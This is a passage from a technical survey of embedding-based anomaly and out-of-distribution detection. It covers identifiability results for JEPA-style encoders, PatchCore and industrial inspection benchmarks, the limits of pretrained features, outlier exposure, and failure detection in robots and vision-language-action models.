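where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. If the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, have as many features as there are latent variables, and make the two views as close as possible, then the embedding of x is Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof splits each feature into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. A part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ between the two views, so with ρ = 0.9 the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.729 for the cubic part. Any nonlinear part makes the views agree less, so the best encoder is linear in z. It must also be a rotation or reflection, because no other linear map keeps a standard Gaussian unchanged.

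Rotations preserve distances, so retraining would give the same nearest neighbours, and those neighbours would have similar latent variables. Under these conditions, this also answers Proposition 2. In one test, Klindt and colleagues scramble the data much as that proposition's proof does, using a rotation that varies with distance from the centre. The distribution remains Gaussian, so the scrambling can't be detected from it, but it can be detected from the pairs of views because it moves the two views in a pair apart. The pairs therefore supply the kind of information beyond the distribution that Le Lan and Dinh argued was necessary.

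The guarantee weakens gradually when training does not reach the optimum. If the loss exceeds its minimum by a small amount δ and the embeddings have the right covariance, the squared error is at most about δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). This bound is about 5.6δ for ρ = 0.9 and 51δ for ρ = 0.99, so it is looser when the two views are almost identical.

The assumptions about the world matter more. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent latent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. They trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian assumptions, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the embeddings. When the angles came from an arm performing a task, a linear function explained at most 50%. One cannot tell from observations alone whether the latent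 variables behind photographs are Gaussian.

### Spheres and other shapes

Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE-JEPA*, argue that a Gaussian is a poor target distribution for embeddings used with nearest-neighbour methods. Its density falls with distance from the centre, so an off-centre point's nearest neighbours lie mostly towards the centre, and averaging over them gives a biased prediction. They instead train embeddings to spread uniformly over a sphere, where neighbours surround each point evenly. This raised a linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 percentage points and a texture-retrieval score by more than six.

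Uneven density also causes false alarms in anomaly detection. Normal points near the edge of a Gaussian are farther from their neighbours, so a single distance threshold flags more of them. Spreading the training embeddings uniformly over a sphere avoids this but is worse, because the distance to the nearest training embedding then has the same distribution from every point on the sphere. A novel input looks as normal as a familiar one wherever it lands, so distances can be faithful to the latent variables and still fail to separate novel inputs from normal ones.

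This is consistent with the good results of the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2 features. The normal data in those tests, such as CIFAR-10, are much less varied than the images DINOv2 was trained on, so they probably fill only a small part of the embedding space.

Some latent variables also do not fit a Gaussian. A joint at 359° is in almost the same position as one at 1°, but a straight line puts those angles at opposite ends. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to curved spaces such as spheres and toruses (the surface of a ring, which suits two joint angles). They showed that when the latent variables are uniform on a sphere and the embeddings are trained to match that distribution, the best encoder again recovers the variables up to a rotation or reflection. The Gaussian is therefore unique only for the flat spaces that Klindt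 and colleagues considered.

In the experiments, a target of the wrong shape distorted the latent space, while one of the right shape improved recovery when training succeeded. Choosing the right target therefore requires knowing the shape of the latent variables before training. This is realistic for a robot arm, but nobody knows the shape for photographs in general.

### Inputs outside the training data

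All of these guarantees concern inputs like those in training. Suppose the data are uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. An encoder can spread them evenly between 0 and 1 with a slope of 0.5 on both intervals, so that z rises from 0 to 0.5 on the first and from 0.5 to 1 on the second. If the encoder is flat between the intervals, its slope correctly gives a density of zero there. But it could also rise to z = 1 at x = 1.5 and fall back to 0.5 at x = 2 without affecting the training loss. The slope at x = 1.25 would then be 1, giving an estimated density twice that of the real data, and the embedding would be 0.75, the same as for data at x = 2.5. Similarly, the theorem of Klindt and colleagues does not constrain the embedding of an image that no values of the latent variables could produce.

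Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether encoders respond usefully to novel inputs. Das and Chaudhari tested a score based on the length of the embedding. LeJEPA's loss multiplies the disagreement between an image's views by the squared length of its embedding. For two images with disagreements of 1 and 4 and available lengths of 10 and 20, the total is 800 if the second image gets the shorter length and 1,700 if it gets the longer one. Training therefore gives shorter embeddings to images whose views disagree more. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with a term that controls lengths and directions separately, which allows this pattern.

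They used an encoder trained this way on ImageNet and flagged images with short embeddings. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.95 for images such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans, and 0.99 for photographs reduced to coarse blocks. The score missed mild blur and changes in contrast, because the training views include such changes and the encoder learns to ignore them. An operator can choose the threshold before training, since the target distribution of lengths is known.

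Short embeddings also occur for familiar images that are hard to interpret, such as a partly hidden ferret. A linear classifier on the embeddings was 76.7% accurate on all ImageNet test images and 91.8% accurate on the 10% with the longest embeddings. Embedding length therefore reflects ambiguity as well as novelty, as does the largest softmax probability.

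## Larger training sets, pretrained models and example anomalies

One way to make an encoder respond to novel inputs is to train it on so many kinds of object that few inputs are entirely new to it. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may learn nothing about fur, but one trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object needs features for fur, feathers, leaves and much else. An unfamiliar animal will probably activate some of these features in an unusual combination. Auxiliary classes improved detection in a similar way in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments. Pretraining extends this approach by training one encoder on a large general collection and reusing it for many tasks.

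*Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual detector as having two stages. The first passes the normal images through the pretrained encoder, whose weights often stay frozen. The second either fits a density to the resulting features or stores them and scores new images by their distance to the nearest ones. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) recounts an early test by Liron Bergman and colleagues, who scored each image by its average distance to its two nearest neighbours, using features from the penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier. This method beat the specialised detectors of the time, even on aerial and scientific images, which ImageNet does not contain.

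Reiss and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and averaging the AUROC over all ten choices of normal class. CSI, a self-supervised method that learns only from the normal images, reached 0.943. Nearest-neighbour detection reached 0.925 with features from a pretrained ResNet and 0.971 with features from DINO, an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels. Training DINO a little further on the normal images raised this to 0.984. Although the detector was given no examples of the anomalies, its encoder had already been trained on similar images, since ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles.

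The training objective also matters. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, reached only 0.781 on the same test. Its nearest neighbours tended to share an image's colours, while DINO's tended to show the same kind of object. Masked autoencoders classify well after retraining with labels, so their representations also seem to contain useful information that distances do not reveal.

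### PatchCore

Factory inspection suits the two-stage method because a factory has many pictures of good parts and few of defective ones. But a scratch may cover a tiny part of a picture, and a single feature vector for the whole image can easily miss it. PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced, therefore compares small patches:

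1. Pass each defect-free image through a network trained on ImageNet, and take the features from its middle layers, which form a grid of positions across the image.
2. Average the features over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood at each position, so that each vector describes a patch and a little of its surroundings.
3. Store the patch vectors in a memory bank M, and keep a small, varied subset of them.
4. For a new image x, find the distance from each patch vector p to its nearest stored vector, and take the largest of these distances.

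The basic score is

s(x) = max over patches p of x ( min over m in M ‖p − m‖ )

The full method also raises the score if the nearest stored patch is far from other stored patches. Roth and colleagues avoid the last layers because these lose local detail and are specialised for ImageNet's classes.

According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a typical product with 200–300 training images yields about 200,000 patch vectors. To shrink this memory bank, PatchCore keeps a subset, which it builds by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those already chosen. Suppose four vectors lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 on a line, and PatchCore can keep two. Starting from 0, it adds 5. A random choice of two would leave out 5 half the time, and normal patches of that rare kind would then look defective.

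On MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 kinds of product and material, PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.991 with a quarter of the vectors and 0.990 with 1%. Combining three networks raised the AUROC to 0.996. The best earlier result was 0.979, from PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian at each image position and uses the Mahalanobis distance. PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images at the best threshold, which was found using the test labels.

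PatchCore does not correct the arbitrary scales of the features. Its success shows that the scales its pretrained network learned work well for close-up pictures of factory products. Normal parts also look much alike, so their patches probably fill a small region of feature space, and a defect can stand out even if the distances are crude. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the pretrained features transfer to the new task.

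### Harder industrial tests

Scores on MVTec AD are now close to the maximum. Its successor, MVTec AD 2, includes transparent and reflective objects, loose heaps of rice and walnuts, and changes in lighting. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that the new benchmark highlights how hard it is to keep a threshold valid when conditions change.

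Its main measure is the pixel-level F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged pixels that are defective and recall R is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. For example, if a scratch covers 100 pixels and the detector flags 150, 50 of them on the scratch, then P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and F1 is 40%. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold, so it cannot be compared with PatchCore's earlier AUROC results.

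*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) keeps PatchCore's basic design but uses DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder with about 840 million parameters. The earlier version, SuperAD, uses DINOv2. The table gives F1 in percent, first under the training lighting and then, after the slash, under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

| Object | PatchCore | SuperAD | SuperADD |
|---|---|---|---|
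| Fabric | 11.5 / 9.8 | 77.4 / 65.3 | 88.5 / 86.1 |
| Rice | 3.8 / 4.2 | 60.9 / 61.2 | 73.8 / 74.3 |
| Vial | 2.3 / 2.2 | 42.8 / 40.8 | 64.4 / 63.5 |
| Can | 0.3 / 0.1 | 17.3 / 1.9 | 11.6 / 0.4 |
| Mean of all eight | 3.7 / 3.4 | 47.8 / 43.2 | 57.4 / 54.4 |

Besides using a better encoder, SuperADD randomly varies the brightness of the training images by up to 20%, which makes the detector less sensitive to brightness. It sets its threshold at 1.3–1.5 times the 95th percentile of patch distances in normal images left out of the memory bank. It still often fails to detect thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing contents, such as an empty vial.

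Newer encoders do not always help. *MATCH* (2026) compared a small DINOv3 with an ImageNet-trained WideResNet on Real-IAD, a set of industrial parts photographed from several angles, and the WideResNet did as well or better with less computation. PatchCore's results also vary by part. On an extended version of that data set, its image AUROC ranged from 0.843 for a crimp terminal to 0.969 for an Ethernet connector (*Real-IAD MVN*, 2026).

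### What pretrained features miss

Some defects lie in the arrangement of parts. Hoshen describes a data set in which every normal picture shows two screws, two washers and two nuts. A picture with one washer and three nuts is anomalous, but each of its patches resembles a normal one. PatchCore scores a picture by its largest patch distance, so the score hardly changes when familiar patches move or repeat. *Flownomaly* (2026), a detector that looks for unusual regions, similarly returned an empty anomaly map for a cable with two wires swapped.

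Niv Cohen and colleagues addressed this by projecting all of an image's patch features onto 500 random directions and making a histogram for each direction, so an extra nut changes the counts. Nearest-neighbour distance between these histograms gave the best overall accuracy on a benchmark of such defects. The method uses prior knowledge that the number of each part matters but the order does not.

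Reiss and colleagues found other weaknesses:

- **Crowded scenes.** With photographs of vehicles as normal and bicycles as anomalies, nearest neighbours on DINO features had an AUROC of 0.615 for whole photographs and 0.734 for cropped objects.
- **Fine distinctions among varied normal data.** On a set of bird photographs, DINO reached 0.939 when one species was normal, but only 0.745 when the normal data were more varied.
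- **Three-dimensional shape.** Hand-designed descriptions of surface shape, which do not change when an object rotates, outperformed learned ones. Combining them with colour features raised the image AUROC from 0.753 to 0.865.
- **Tables.** Nearest neighbours on the original measurements averaged 0.902, compared with 0.894 and 0.876 on features from two self-supervised methods. There was no large pretrained encoder for arbitrary tables.

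Hoshen argues that a better general-purpose encoder cannot remove all such failures. Suppose the normal data are pictures of birds and the anomaly is a bird with a very long beak. The encoder must represent beak length to detect it, but nobody knows in advance which attribute will matter, so the encoder must also represent colour, pose, background and many others. Ordinary variation in those attributes can then hide the long beak, just as a thousand irrelevant variables would hide the setosa flower. Under a simplified Gaussian model, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen showed that a detector's sensitivity, defined as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes.

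Hoshen calls this a "no free lunch" principle and concludes that the best features for a task are the smallest set that includes the anomalous attribute. The calculation assumes that the anomaly affects few attributes and that the detector has no reason to give those attributes more weight. The argument is therefore strongest for subtle anomalies, on which pretrained encoders do worst.

### Results from larger models

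Li and colleagues examined how detection changes with the size of the model and its training data. They tested 12 models, with ImageNet as the normal data and ImageNet-OOD as the near OOD data, and again divided the error into that caused by indistinguishable features and that caused by irrelevant ones. Error from indistinguishable features fell very slowly as models grew. It was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2, meaning the linear oracle's AUROC was below 0.95.

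They also tested six practical scores on each model, including the Mahalanobis distance and max logit, and even the best remained well below the oracle. Selecting features with knowledge of the OOD images recovered much of the difference, so larger models still have the problem that Hoshen describes, with useful features hidden among irrelevant ones. They reached the same conclusion in an extended comparison of 54 models, covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Li and colleagues still recommend extensive pretraining over many classes for anyone who uses a classifier as a detector, since it generally improves results.

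### Outlier exposure

If the difficulty is not knowing which features matter, examples of anomalies can help. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018. It trains a classifier to give the correct label on normal images and to be uncertain about a set of example outliers. With K classes, the loss is

L = E_in[ −log p(y | x) ] + α E_out[ −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′) ]

The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over normal images x with labels y. The second is an average over outliers x′, and α sets its weight. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For an outlier with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 0.84 and the second term is 1.84. If the three probabilities were equal, the term would be 1.10. Training lowers the classifier's confidence on the outliers, so the largest softmax probability can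 serve as a score.

The loss does not directly constrain the model on images that differ from both the normal data and the outliers. Choosing the outliers therefore means assuming what anomalies will look like, much like choosing the second density in a density ratio.

A few example anomalies can be enough to train an effective detector. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), Lukas Ruff, Robert Vandermeulen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish normal images from just 64 random natural images. On an ImageNet benchmark, these classifiers outperformed the best deep anomaly detectors of the time, which used no example anomalies. Ruff and colleagues attribute this to the structure of images at several scales, which makes each example unusually informative. But the anomalies in the test were also natural images, so the random examples were the same general kind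 of image.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the match is worse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with photographs of other objects as outliers. Exposure to these outliers improved detection on most test sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs. It also reduced accuracy on familiar classes, and by over 10% when their appearance had changed. A classifier trained to be uncertain about many kinds of images may also become uncertain about an unusual picture of a dog that it should recognise. For a system that must keep working in bad weather, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

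### An added "other" class

A more direct approach is to add an "other" class and train it on example anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

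This was a severe test, because two kinds of object are a poor sample of everything else. Even so, using a single "other" class limits what the encoder learns. When cups and skyscrapers share a label, the encoder only has to separate both from keyboards and porcupines. Separate labels would also make it learn how cups and skyscrapers differ, and those features may help with later objects. Li and colleagues conclude that the method needs examples representative of the anomalies that will occur, and that this is often unrealistic, as in driving, where each surprise may be different.

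### Detecting failures in robots

Recent robotics studies apply feature scores to much larger models, with mixed results. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. Their detector uses a frozen pretrained video encoder and a network that predicts the next frame's features. They trained one version on successful readings and another on known failures, such as a blocked view. A video counts as OOD if its score is above the threshold for both versions.

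The OOD test set had 53 videos with glare, shadows or blur. The Mahalanobis distance detected all 53 with thresholds at either the 90th or the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. Euclidean distance from the calibration mean detected 55% at the 90th percentile and 38% at the 95th. Ho and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance did badly because it ignores how the features vary together. The error in predicting the next frame's features, which needs no covariance matrix, detected 91% at the 90th percentile.

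They also warn that the Mahalanobis distance overfitted the calibration videos. Inverting a large covariance matrix estimated from little data is unstable, so the detector may flag any video that differs from the calibration set, including successful ones. The paper's figures don't make clear how often this happened. The reported accuracy on successful videos is exactly 90% at the 90th percentile and 95% at the 95th, but neither percentage of the 45 successful test videos is a whole number. Without a reliable count of false alarms, perfect detection of the OOD videos is weak evidence that the detector works.

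The Mahalanobis distance also gave useful but uneven results for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used the distance from a model's last-layer features to those of its fine-tuning data to predict failures in six real-world tasks. On a kitchen task, the AUPR was 1.00 with a model called X-VLA but only 0.62 with a larger model, π0.5. For π0.5, checking whether the robot's successive plans agreed gave an AUPR of 0.99 on that task.

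The distance tended to detect failures earlier, and the check on plans was more accurate overall, so Seligmann and colleagues combine the two and raise an alarm if either score is too high. They point out that an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure, and that a robot can fail without any unusual features. For example, the combined detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

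In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues tested how well detectors transfer to new tasks. They disturbed π0.5's camera images in simulation with noise, blur, colour changes or obstructions. They fitted detectors on three tasks and tested them on three others. For scores at each planning step, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.986 on the first three tasks to 0.859 on the others, and that of a variational autoencoder fell from 0.859 to 0.796.

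Bhardwaj and colleagues say that density-based detectors memorize the training tasks. The results fit this, since features from a new task are probably unlike those used to fit the detector, even when the images are undisturbed. But an AUROC of 0.859 means the detector still responded strongly to the disturbances, so any memorization was only partial.

Their alternative uses the features to estimate one relevant quantity, the fraction of the task that remains. If half of the expected time has passed but the estimate is still 0.8, the robot is behind schedule by 0.3, and a large enough delay raises an alarm. On the new tasks, this method had an AUROC of 0.833 for single planning steps, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance. For whole attempts, it reached 0.851, compared with 0.719 for the Mahalanobis distance. Like the histograms of nuts and washers, this measure is based on knowledge of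 the task.

### What "in-distribution" means after broad pretraining

The training set defines what is in-distribution for a classifier trained on ten classes of photograph. This definition is less useful for an encoder trained on much of the internet, because almost any ordinary photograph may resemble something in its training data. If the encoder was trained without labels, "novel category" also has no literal meaning, because the training data had no labeled categories to compare a new one with.

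The detectors in this section therefore use a reference set smaller than the pretraining data. PatchCore compares a picture of a part with a few hundred pictures of good parts, Seligmann and colleagues use the fine-tuning data, and Ho and colleagues use calibration videos. A picture of a dog is then anomalous on a production line, even if the encoder was pretrained on many pictures of dogs. The pretraining data still matter because they influence which differences the features capture.

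DINO's pretraining data include objects like those in CIFAR-10, so its good results on that benchmark are weak evidence of how well it handles an object unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as a newly designed machine part. Testing that case requires knowing what the pretraining data contain, which is difficult when the collection is too large to inspect.

A reference set also doesn't specify which differences matter. Reiss and colleagues imagine two companies looking for anomalies in cars, one interested in new models and the other in unusual driving. Both could start from the same encoder and normal data, but each would regard the other's discoveries as false alarms. Hoshen's proposed challenge, to find the most anomalous image in ImageNet, provides no reference set, so a detector would need criteria for both what is normal and which differences matter.
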